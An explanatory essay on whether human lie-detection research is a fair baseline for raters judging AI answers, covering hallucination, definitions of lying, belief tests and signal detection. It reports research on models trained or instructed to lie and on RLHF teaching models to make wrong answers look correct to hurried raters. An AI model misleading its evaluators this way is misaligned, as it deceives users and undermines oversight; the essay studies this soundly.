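# Detecting lies and detecting honest-seeming errors in AI answers

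## What lies, honest errors and trained-in persuasive falsehoods are

A rater is a person who reads an AI system's answer and judges whether it is correct, or how good it is. Developers train their systems on these judgements, so a false answer that gets past a rater can shape later answers. Commentators sometimes compare raters' skill with people's ability to spot lies, which researchers have studied for much longer. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the best-known review of that research, found that people sorted lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether a false AI answer is a lie, a mistake, or something that ordinary speech has no word for.

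### One wrong answer, three histories

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002, but both the title and the year were wrong. DeepSeek and Llama came up with different titles and placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007.

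The ChatGPT answer looks plausible because theses in that field do have titles like that. The same text could have been produced in three ways. Somebody might have instructed the system to give a false title to anyone who asked. The system might have had no reliable information about this thesis and produced a likely-looking string of words. Or its makers might have trained it on the judgments of people who liked specific, confident answers and had no time to check them, and the training strengthened whatever helped wrong answers to pass.

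Kalai and colleagues would attribute the real answer to the second history. A language model (the program behind these chatbots) learns statistical patterns from a huge amount of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later stages could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well.

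Deliberate falsehoods can look like ordinary mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a contest in detecting AI lies in July 2026, published samples from models that the organisers had instructed or trained to lie. One sample gave Laramie as the capital of Wyoming, and another credited the *Aeneid* to Ovid. Some were more obviously false, such as one that described Somalia as a delicious type of pasta, but nothing in the terse ones shows that the model had been instructed or trained to lie.

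### Lies, honest errors and hallucinations

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. The traditional one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it is true. Jokes and stage lines normally fail the last condition. A statement that meets all four is a lie even if nobody believes it.

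A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes is true. In the encyclopedia's example, George says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and believes it, but he is wrong. Levine (2014), a communication researcher, similarly defines honest communication as communication that lacks deceptive purpose, intent or awareness and need not be accurate.

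Less obviously, a lie need not be false. In Sartre's story "The Wall", Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, and to mislead the guards he names the cemetery. Gris happens to be in the cemetery. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he told them was true. Belief and truth can therefore vary separately:

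| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | Honest and correct: a person who accepts the astronomy says that the Earth revolves around the Sun | Honest error: George on the enemy's weapons |
| **The speaker disbelieves it and wants the hearer to believe it** | A lie that comes out true: Ibbieta on the cemetery | Ordinary lie: a writer invents a secret family passage into the Colosseum |

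The Colosseum example comes from *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025), which defines deception as a mismatch between what an author claims and what the author believes. The paper also points out that someone who rejects the astronomical sentence might write it anyway to seem informed. The sentence would then belong one row down, because it would be deceptive but still correct.

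A person trying to catch lies sorts statements by row, according to whether the speaker believes them, while a rater checking answers for correctness sorts them by column, according to whether they are true. Both give the same verdict on an honest truth and on an ordinary lie. They differ on honest errors and on true statements that the speaker believes are false.

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a language model states as fact without being told to. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, and they note that it is also commonly used for output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Neither definition depends on what the model believes, so a hallucination isn't necessarily an honest error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) recounts the case of lawyers who paid a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research with invented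 cases in it. The lawyers believed the cases were real, so their error was honest. It is harder to say whether the program that invented the cases also made an honest error.

### What a model believes

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs as a person does. The case for using the word is that some facts seem to guide a model's output across many settings. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Paris when asked for the capital of France, and also gives directions to Paris when a traveller asks only how to get to the capital.

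The case against relying on it is that a few lines of text can change what the model appears to believe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) added a line to the standing instructions of Google's Gemini saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen, and the researchers found that, under normal circumstances, it was very hard to talk Gemini out of this. They think it is more accurate to say that the instructions changed the model's belief than that the model lied. Other instructions were easier to undo. When a prompt cast Gemini as, for example, a secret service agent covering up a breach at the secure facility he guards, asking it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. A false statement from Gemini might therefore belong in either row of the table, depending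 on whether the earlier text had changed its belief.

Ren and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to mislead, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say otherwise. If the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, they count it as a lie. If the neutral answers contradict one another, they record "no belief".

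A good many hallucinations probably belong to that last category. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. By the MASK rule it had no belief about the birthday, so none of the three dates fits either row of the table. Kalai and colleagues compare such answers to a student's bluff in a written exam, a specific answer offered with little confidence. A bluff is not quite an honest error, because the student doesn't believe it is true, and it is not a lie on the traditional definition, because the student doesn't believe it is false either.

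EleutherAI objects that the substitute, checking a statement against a belief, leaves out the intention to mislead. A related benchmark, Liars' Bench, counted an answer as deceptive even though the model had said that Ankara is in Turkey and announced that it would give a deceptive answer before placing Ankara in Luxembourg. Hardly anybody would call that lying. Smith and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a model keeping up a lie may also keep it up under neutral questioning, so the method would record the lie as a belief. Other ways of looking for the belief have not resolved the problem so far. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The substitute is still the best definition available, and it works tolerably for plain facts.

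### What happens to the ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People first evaluate a set of the model's outputs. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those evaluations, because asking a person about every new output would cost too much. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

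Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that this process can confuse. The first is the correctness of the answer, which developers actually want but would need careful experts with no time limit to establish. The second is the rating an ordinary person gives within a few minutes. The third is the reward model's imitation of that rating, and training directly increases only this one. Hurried people overlook subtle errors, and earlier studies cited in the paper found that they approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. The reward model learns these habits from the ratings. A language model can then gain reward by making its answers more correct or by making them look more correct, and the training does not distinguish between the two.

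A trained-in persuasive falsehood is a false answer that training has made convincing, though nobody asked for deception. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry and report finding it in an experiment with time-limited raters. They call misleading output intended sophistry when researchers cause it on purpose, for example by training a model to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

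This doesn't mean that RLHF makes models less truthful overall. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and similar methods with reducing some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes RLHF's net effect on hallucination as debated. Training on approval may well remove the errors that raters notice while leaving the others in place or making them more convincing.

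If raters approve half of a model's wrong answers, they may be careless, or they may be doing about as well as anyone does at judging confident statements from the text alone. To tell which, we need a baseline for how well people perform on a comparable task. The choice of task also affects the remedy. Raters might need more suspicion if approving a false answer is like being taken in by a liar, or more time and a reference book if it is more like missing an error in proofreading.

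### Scoring a judge

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The catch rate is the share of false statements or wrong answers that a judge marks as such. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts, which is one minus the catch rate. Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. The base rate is the proportion of false items in the set.

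Suppose there are two raters, Ann and Ben. Ann catches 50% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. Ben catches 90% and wrongly rejects 50%. On a set of 100 answers, half of them wrong, each gets 70 verdicts right. If only 20 of the 100 are wrong, Ann gets 82 right and Ben 58. Their ability hasn't changed. Ann's score rises because she leans towards approval and more of the answers are right. But she lets through 10 of the 20 wrong answers, while Ben lets through 2.

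Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates skill from this kind of leaning. Each item gives the judge some impression of wrongness, and the judge marks an item as wrong when the impression passes a threshold. Wrong items tend to give stronger impressions than right ones, but the two spreads overlap. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both of the judge's rates together. Skill is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in standard deviations, and its symbol is d':

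d' = z(catch rate) − z(share of true items marked false)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Ann's d' is 0 + 1.28 and Ben's is 1.28 − 0, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong. A judge who cannot tell them apart has a d' of 0. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that d' is free of bias only if both spreads are normal and equally wide, and that this cannot be confirmed from simple yes-or-no verdicts. Calculating d' also requires both rates. A false approval rate on its own cannot show whether raters have become less skilled or just readier to approve.

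Base rates also complicate comparisons between the two fields. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, 343 saw exactly half lies and half truths. The AI answers a rater judges can have any mix of true and false.

"False positive" means opposite things in the two literatures. Stanislaw and Todorov list lie detection among the uses of signal detection theory and treat the lie as the signal, so a false positive is a truth that the judge calls a lie. Wen and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the rater approves. Its counterpart in the psychology studies is a missed lie. Comparing the two false positive rates would therefore mean comparing undue suspicion with undue trust.

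### Four positions

There are four main answers to whether the record on lies is the right comparison for raters.

- **Human lie detection is the baseline.** A rater faces a confident statement that may be false, much as a judge in a lie-detection experiment does, so the 54% record is the natural place to start.
- **AI errors lack the cues that lies give off.** A model that is merely wrong has no motive to hide and shows no strain in hiding it, so the record on lies may flatter what raters can do.
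- **Raters check facts, not sincerity.** Their job is to compare an answer with a source, a calculation or their own knowledge, and the better comparison is with people who look for mistakes.
- **Training on approval produces a third kind of falsehood.** When a model has learned from raters' verdicts which wrong answers get through, neither liars nor honestly mistaken people are a safe guide to how often raters will catch it.

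## The case for human lie detection as the baseline

Suppose a rater has two minutes to judge a chatbot's answer to the question about Adam Kalai's dissertation and can't look anything up. The answer gives a title and a year. The rater has to judge it by how it reads and by whatever he happens to know about computer science theses. A judge in a lie-detection experiment is in much the same position, because he has to decide whether a stranger's statement is true without being able to check the facts. The liar has a motive and the chatbot may have none, but Bond and DePaulo note that experimenters keep judges ignorant of motives too.

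People judging lies and people rating AI answers also both seem to lean towards belief, though the evidence is thinner for raters. Wen and colleagues describe raters' weakness for assertive, long or flattering answers, which looks like truth bias, but the raters may simply have missed the flaws. The more practical reason for the comparison is that psychologists have measured lie detection since the 1940s, while research on raters of AI answers has produced far less data.

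### What the 54% measures

Bond and DePaulo collected the English-language reports available before September 2005 on how accurately people tell lies from truths. They found 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 judges, most often students, each heard 16 strangers make one statement of about 52 seconds, usually on video with sound. Half of the statements were lies. The judges had no training or polygraph, could not check what they heard, and gave their verdicts immediately.

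The judges accepted 61% of the truths and caught 47% of the lies. The average d' was 0.24, compared with 1.28 for each of the two imaginary raters in the previous section, Ann and Ben.

Accuracy varied little around the average. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth verdicts, the best scored 73% and the worst 31%, but scores varied most where there were few judgments to average. The middle half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated a standard deviation between studies of about 4.5 percentage points. Researchers had tested murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies in police interrogations, and scores stayed within a few points of 50%. This consistency makes the average attractive as a baseline, since it might also hold in a new setting.

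Professional experience barely improves accuracy either. The review includes 2,842 people whose work exposes them to liars, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. They scored 54.51%, against 53.31% for everyone else, and the gap shrank to half a percentage point when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. In 20 comparisons where professionals and novices judged the same statements, the novices did very slightly better, but chance easily explains the difference. Across all the studies, professionals were more likely to call a statement a lie, which in signal detection terms means they had a lower threshold for suspecting a lie but were about as good at telling lies from truths.

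Averages could hide a few gifted lie detectors, and Bond and DePaulo looked for them in a later analysis. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than the best scores that guessing alone would have produced. If the comparison with raters holds, a developer who hires people experienced at spotting dishonesty will get more rejections but hardly any more accuracy. These studies did not test whether experience with an answer's subject helps.

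### Lies in writing

Most of the judges in this record watched and listened to a speaker, while a rater usually reads, but this difference matters less than one might expect. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who saw silent video scored 50.5%, close to chance, and people who got both picture and sound scored 54%. Across ten experimental comparisons, people were more accurate with written transcripts than with silent video. Accuracy with transcripts did not differ significantly from accuracy with sound, or with sound and picture together. People's small ability to detect lies seems to come mostly from the words. *I Told You So! Verbal Cue Beliefs Are Associated with Truth Detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2025) likewise found that the format of a statement made no significant difference to how well people told truths from lies. However, across five comparisons people believed transcripts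 less often than video with sound, so truth bias may be weaker when people read.

Transcripts record speech, but *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) tested lies composed in writing, with money at stake. People online described a real plan for the weekend and then wrote a false one, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed it. Each judge read a single statement and earned £0.50 for a correct verdict. Judges working without software were right 46.47% of the time. With roughly 510 judges, the shortfall from 50% could be chance, but the result shows no sign of skill.

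The judges also labeled only 19.22% of the statements as lies, even though the researchers had told them that half were. They were right about 40.82% of the statements they labeled as lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, these figures imply that the judges caught about 16% of the lies and mislabeled about 23% of the truths. The wording contained some clues that the judges didn't manage to use, because a language model that von Schenk and colleagues trained on such statements classified 66.86% of them correctly.

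Weekend plans are private, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the things people ask chatbots about. *Why Don't People Lie More?* uses news events, which are a closer match. Students recorded true and false videos about these events, and online viewers did little better than chance at judging which were true, even with a reward for guessing correctly.

### The presumption of honesty

Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that people miss so many lies because they presume that others are honest and give up the presumption only in particular circumstances. In his view, the presumption lets an occasional lie succeed but still serves people well, because it makes communication efficient and most of what people tell one another is honest anyway.

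Some arithmetic with the rates from Bond and DePaulo's review shows how the presumption can pay. A judge who catches 47% of false statements and accepts 61% of true ones has an accuracy of

accuracy = (share false × 47%) + (share true × 61%)

| Share of statements that are false | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everything | Share of the judge's "false" verdicts that are right |
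|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% | 54.7% |
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% | 11.8% |
| 2% | 60.7% | 98% | 2.4% |

The judge's accuracy rises by almost seven points from the top row to the bottom, although the judge's skill stays the same. In the bottom row, 20 of every 1,000 statements are false. The judge catches about 9 of them and wrongly rejects about 382 true statements. Someone who believes every statement misses all 20 but is right 98% of the time. When lies are that rare, and missing one is no worse than making a false accusation, a person with a d' of 0.24 does better to believe every statement than to try to spot the lies.

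The 54% alone should therefore never be the target for a set of AI answers with a different mix of lies and truths. A fair comparison needs the 47% and the 61% separately. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) gives lie researchers a similar warning about percentage correct.

The table assumes that the two rates stay the same as lies become rarer. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have some idea of how common lying is in a given setting. The adaptive lie detector account, a rival to Levine's truth-default theory, gives this knowledge a larger role. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. In the adaptive account, people use whatever information they have, and when a statement itself offers little evidence, they rely on what usually happens in such situations. They believe strangers because strangers are usually honest, and they should lean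 towards disbelief in a setting full of liars.

If the adaptive account is right, telling raters that half of the answers are wrong should remove most of their bias towards approval. The judges of the weekend plans were told that half of the plans were lies and still accused fewer than one author in five, which suggests that the default to belief persists despite such information. But some judges may have held back out of kindness, because each accusation took £2 from the author.

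Bond and DePaulo favour a similar explanation, that people avoid calling a statement a lie because doing so accuses the speaker of being a liar, which is a serious charge. If that reluctance produces most of the truth bias, the comparison with raters is weaker, since marking a chatbot's answer wrong insults nobody. Levine's explanation supports the baseline better, as does a simpler one, that people tend to believe statements delivered smoothly. In *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019), students watched videos of people describing simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. The students were more inclined to believe descriptions that the speaker had practised, whether true or false. Chatbots write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so raters may well be more inclined to believe them too.

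### Lies that come to light later

Lie researchers raise the most damaging objection, which is that people outside the laboratory seldom catch a lie by studying the person who tells it. In 2002, Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. According to *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023), the students caught only 14.9% of these lies at the time of telling, and 60.3% came out more than a day later. The students learned of the lies mainly from other people (32%), physical evidence (18%), unprompted confessions (8%) or some combination of these. An experiment that demands an immediate verdict rules out all these sources. The 54% therefore measures how people judge when they have no evidence, which Bond and DePaulo list among their reservations about the research.

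The recall studies also have a weakness, because people can't recall a lie they never discovered. The 14.9% is a share of discovered lies, so the share of all lies that people catch on the spot must be even lower.

Demeanour may also play a larger part in people's memories than Park and colleagues found. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020), 73% of the 26 students who described one particular lie mentioned evidence or other circumstances, compared with 19% when the same students had said how lies can be detected in general. But 81% of the 26 mentioned the liar's behaviour or words.

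Critics also complain that laboratory judges can't ask questions. *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016) reports an experiment in which buyers judged sellers' recommendations and could sometimes question them. Sellers met buyers face to face and had ten seconds to recommend one of two products. The seller always earned €20 if the buyer chose red, while the buyer earned €20 only by choosing the colour of a card that the seller had drawn in private. Buyers were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation when it was good for them. The comparable figure in Bond and DePaulo's review, the difference between how often judges believed truths and how often they believed lies, is about 9 points. In half of the rounds, buyers had another 90 seconds to question the seller, but the researchers found little sign that this helped. Laboratory judges do not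 seem to be held back by a lack of money or conversation, which leaves a lack of evidence as the remaining explanation.

A defender of the baseline can accept all of this and reply that hurried raters lack evidence too. A rater with a few minutes for each answer cannot wait a day for a third party to supply the facts, and if the truth comes out a week later, the rating may already have been used in training. People also don't always look for evidence when they could. Junger and colleagues surveyed Dutch adults about fraud, most of it online. Of the 958 who described how they had avoided falling for an attempt, only 7.8% had searched for further information.

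The same survey also shows the limits of this reply. Some 69% of those people said they had recognised the fraud from what they knew about fraud, and many of them had noticed mistakes in the message. A rater sometimes has relevant knowledge too, unlike a judge listening to a stranger's weekend plans. Anyone who knows that Cheyenne is the capital of Wyoming will reject Laramie without judging how sincere the answer sounds. But few people know the title of Kalai's thesis, and the record on lies is a reasonable baseline for answers like that, which the rater neither knows about nor has time to check. If that record carries over unchanged, raters will approve a little over half of the wrong answers of this kind and reject nearly four in ten of the right ones.

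## The case that AI errors lack the cues lies give off

A man who lies about his weekend plans has to hide the real ones, make up others and hope nobody notices. When ChatGPT gave the wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, it probably had no correct title to hide. If lying leaves traces, the chatbot's answer should contain fewer of them than the man's.

The argument against using lie detection as the baseline is that AI errors lack the cues lies give off. A cue is an observable difference between lies and truths, and a judge who can't check a statement needs one to tell them apart. Researchers trace cues to the effects of lying on the liar. A model that is merely wrong isn't lying, so its false answers should look just like its true ones. If so, people who score 54% on lies should score about 50% on AI errors, and results from lie detection overstate how well they can spot those errors.

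### What lying demands of a liar

Much of the research on cues goes back to a theory that Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal published in 1981. According to *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012), the theory names four processes that can make a liar behave differently from an honest person: general arousal, emotions such as fear or guilt, mental effort (usually called cognitive load), and the attempt to control one's own behaviour.

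Later researchers divided the mental effort of lying into parts. According to Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, a liar has to hold the truth in mind while composing a false answer, stop himself from blurting it out, switch between true and false replies, and watch how the listener reacts. In one theory they describe, a question brings the truth to mind automatically, so the liar has to suppress it. In their experiment, students read general-knowledge sentences and, as instructed, either told the truth or lied about whether each one was correct, while also memorising the last word of every sentence. The students answered faster and followed instructions more reliably when telling the truth, except when they had the most words to remember. So even a yes-or-no lie about a plain fact takes some effort.

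Emotion requires the speaker to care about the deception, for instance because he fears getting caught. Self-control requires him to have some idea of how liars look and to try not to look like one. The effort can backfire, because a liar who worries about fidgeting may hold himself unnaturally still (Poppe, van der Zee and colleagues, 2024, *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception*). Some studies have found that liars move their legs more than honest people, and others that they move them less.

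The table compares these demands with what happens when a person is sincerely wrong and when a language model hallucinates.

| Source of cues | What it requires of the speaker | Sincere human error | Hallucination | Would it show in text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the truth | Knowing the truth and holding it back | Absent, because the speaker takes the error for the truth | Absent if the model has no settled answer | Rarely, since the likeliest sign is a slow reply |
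| Inventing | Making up plausible content | Sometimes, as when people fill gaps in memory without noticing | Present, but the model composes its true answers in the same way | Possibly, as vague or thin detail |
| Keeping the story consistent | Remembering the invention and fitting new claims to it | Mostly absent, because the speaker reports what he believes | Partly present, because later sentences have to fit earlier ones | Yes, if the speaker slips into contradiction |
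| Emotion and motive | Caring whether the deception succeeds | Absent, though the speaker may be nervous for other reasons | No known counterpart to fear or guilt | Possibly, as negative wording |
| Self-control | Trying to look honest | Weak, since the speaker may want to look credible but has nothing to hide | Absent if the model isn't trying to deceive | Possibly, as evasive or impersonal wording |

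The argument holds up fairly well here. Sincere human errors and hallucinations both lack most of the cues that should give a liar away. The argument is weakest on suppressing the truth, because a model sometimes gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly when asked neutrally. Such a model is closer to a liar, but any trace of the conflict may stay inside the program. In EleutherAI's published samples, a model instructed or trained to lie could name Laramie as the capital of Wyoming without any sign of hesitation.

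Some hallucinations look more honest than lies are expected to look. Velutharambath and colleagues summarise several theories of deceptive writing, which predict that liars use shorter and simpler sentences, say "I" less often, mention fewer sights, sounds and times, and avoid names and places that somebody could check. But ChatGPT's false answer about Kalai's dissertation included a full title and a year, and the lawyers who paid the $5,000 fine had submitted whole court cases that a program had invented. A reader who took checkable detail as a sign of honesty would have trusted both the answer and the cases.

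### How large the cues are

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) pooled 116 studies of 158 possible cues to lying. Most had little or no connection with lying. Fifty of the cues appeared in at least six studies, which makes their estimates more reliable, and 14 of those 50 differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers. Ten of the 14 involved the voice, face or body at least in part, so a reader would miss some or all of what they convey.

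Researchers measure a cue by d, the difference between its average in lies and its average in truths, in standard deviations. d' measures the same kind of difference in the judge's impressions of the statements, while d measures it in the statements themselves. The largest d among the 14 cues was 0.55, for how direct and involved a speaker sounds, and the smallest was 0.12, for how pleasant the face looks. Sporer and Schwandt later pooled 41 studies of nine cues in speech, including pauses, errors and speaking rate. Spence and colleagues report that only two of the nine were reliable. Liars spoke at a higher pitch (d = 0.268) and took longer to begin their answers (d = 0.177).

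These numbers are easier to interpret as accuracy. Suppose that half of the statements are lies and a judge relies on a single cue, measuring it exactly and putting the threshold in the best place. Then

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ reverses the z of the earlier formula, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use the same conversion.

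| Cue | d | Accuracy of a judge who uses it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant face | 0.12 | 52.4% |
| Delay before answering | 0.177 | 53.5% |
| Pitch of voice | 0.268 | 55.3% |
| Directness and involvement | 0.55 | 60.8% |

A machine that did nothing but measure pitch would therefore beat the average person in Bond and DePaulo's review by about a point.

The true cue sizes may be even smaller. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show that published cue sizes may be greatly inflated. Small studies can detect only large differences, so when the real difference is slight, the studies that report a significant result tend to be those in which chance exaggerated it. If journals prefer significant results, the published average is too high.

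Individual studies also differ from the averages. Spence and colleagues recorded 19 native speakers of Italian giving true and false opinions. The speakers took longer to answer and talked more slowly when they lied, but their average pitch did not differ significantly. Nineteen people are too few to overturn a review of 41 studies, but an interviewer who relied on pitch would have learned little from this group.

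Body movement may reveal more about lying than these figures suggest. Poppe and colleagues analysed recordings of 90 people who wore motion-capture suits during an interview. Some had taken a £5 note from a wallet and had to claim they had handed the wallet in. A program using features of the interviewees' movement separated liars from truth-tellers more than 65% of the time, compared with 52.8% for human judges. Raters can't see movement when they read an AI answer, though seeing it helped the human judges in this study only a little.

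### What a judge would lose

Defenders of the lie-detection baseline reasonably reply that judges who hardly benefit from cues lose little when the cues disappear. People beat guessing by four percentage points when detecting lies, so that is the most a rater can lose if AI errors carry no cues at all.

The loss looks equally small as a change in the catch rate. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. If they lost all ability to tell the two apart but stayed just as suspicious overall, they would judge 43% of each to be lies, and their catch rate would drop by four percentage points. Few studies of raters are precise enough to detect a difference of that size.

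Lies may give off useful cues that people miss because they look for the wrong ones. If so, better training could make lie judges much more accurate, while raters of AI answers would have no such cues to learn. The popular belief about eye contact seems to support this possibility. A survey in 58 countries found that in 51 of them, the sign of lying people named most often involved gaze, but averted eyes are not a valid sign of lying.

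In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested this explanation by looking at what people's verdicts depend on instead of what people say they depend on. They gathered 128 documents in which judges had rated speakers' honesty and researchers had measured the speakers' behaviour. They then correlated each cue with the verdicts, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Eye contact mattered much less than people claim, with a correlation of only −0.15 with a verdict of deception. An impression of incompetence mattered most, at 0.59. Judges were also suspicious of accounts that didn't place events in a time and setting (0.50) and of accounts that seemed inconsistent or ambivalent (0.49).

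The cues that make people suspicious matched well with those that actually accompany lies, with correlations of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. For example, people take a lack of detail as a sign of lying, and liars do give slightly fewer details.

To separate the judge's mistakes from the difficulty of the task, Hartwig and Bond used a framework called the lens model, in which the judge sees the truth only through a set of imperfect cues. It expresses accuracy as a product:

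accuracy correlation = R(deception) × R(verdict) × G

R(deception) is how well the cues, combined statistically, predict whether the speaker is lying. R(verdict) is how well the same cues predict what the judge will decide. G is how closely the two sets of predictions agree. The formula assumes the errors in the two predictions are unrelated.

In an invented example where R(deception) is 0.3, G is 0.9 and the remaining term is 0.8, accuracy is about 0.22. Teaching the judge to use the cues perfectly would raise G to 1 and accuracy to 0.24, while doubling R(deception) to 0.6 would raise accuracy to 0.43. G is also very high in the real data, and Hartwig and Bond conclude that weak cues are the main reason people fail to detect lies. They expect more from making liars behave differently, for example through better interviewing, than from telling judges what to look for.

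If an AI error has none of these cues, R(deception) is zero, and so is the product. The argument from missing cues is therefore right about the direction of the change, but the change is small because R(deception) is already small for human lies.

The reply has a gap, however, because it assumes that raters remain as suspicious as judges of lies. Hartwig and Bond's figures give a reason to doubt that. Several of the things that arouse suspicion are only loosely related to lying:

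| Impression of the speaker or statement | Correlation with a verdict of deception | Correlation with actual deception |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Uncertain voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Detailed | −0.37 | −0.20 |

The near-zero figure for competence is rough because it comes from only three studies with 90 speakers. But a fluent, detailed chatbot answer gives readers little reason for suspicion on any of these counts, whether it is right or wrong, so raters may accept more of both. If they do, accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers would still be about 50%, but the catch rate could fall far below 43%.

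### Lies and errors with the same content

Most studies of lying compare true statements with false ones, so they can't show whether a lie reads differently from an honest error. Velutharambath and colleagues designed a set of texts called DEFABEL to separate what a writer believes from what is true. In it, an argument that the Earth is flat counts as honest if its writer believes it and deceptive otherwise.

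The first version used 30 of the 50 questions from a test of common misconceptions, chosen because a sample of Germans disagreed on them most. Other participants had to write a persuasive text arguing for a statement, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then reported whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 German texts, of which 643 were deceptive.

The researchers worried that arguing for a claim might lead people to believe it, which would make the labels unreliable. In two later versions, one German and one English, participants each saw ten statements and picked the one they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and explained their reasons, then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite. They expected a bonus for convincing writing and thought their texts would appear in a public forum. These versions contain 968 German and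 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

The researchers measured features that earlier work had associated with lying, including sentence length, pronouns, emotional words and variety of vocabulary. After they corrected for the number of features tested, none correlated significantly with deception in any of the three versions. Programs trained to spot the deceptive texts did about as well as random guessing. Language models given the same task mostly classified the writers as truthful, and often explained their answers by whether the claim was factually correct, although their instructions said that intention mattered more than factual accuracy.

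This result undermines the contrast between AI errors and lies by suggesting that some lies lack cues too. If a written lie about camels' humps reads the same as an honest error about them, the missing cues can't make AI errors harder to catch than lies of that kind. The DEFABEL texts also resemble what raters see, because they are short arguments about general knowledge. But the writers had little at stake and didn't need to invent much, since anyone who has heard that camels store water in their humps can repeat it. A false alibi takes more work and might leave more cues. The judges in these tests were also programs, although a human reader would have had the same words to go on.

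Computers detect lies more accurately in other collections. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 computer models built to detect human lies from text alone, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on an even mix of lies and truths. Methods in which trained people code a statement's content reach about 70%. Because such different approaches reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70–75%. Large language models have not raised that ceiling, and did slightly worse on average than simpler statistical methods.

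It is hard to say how much of the 74.4% reflects lying. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In the most popular data, genuine hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers, so a program can score well by recognising where a review came from. To check for this kind of shortcut, Loconte and colleagues looked at models tested on data from a new source and found that accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points on average. In some earlier studies, it fell to chance when the type of lie changed. Velutharambath and colleagues found that individual cues were also inconsistent. A higher score for how authentic the writing sounds was associated with honesty in two sets of opinions, but with deception in a set of everyday statements and a set of personal plans.

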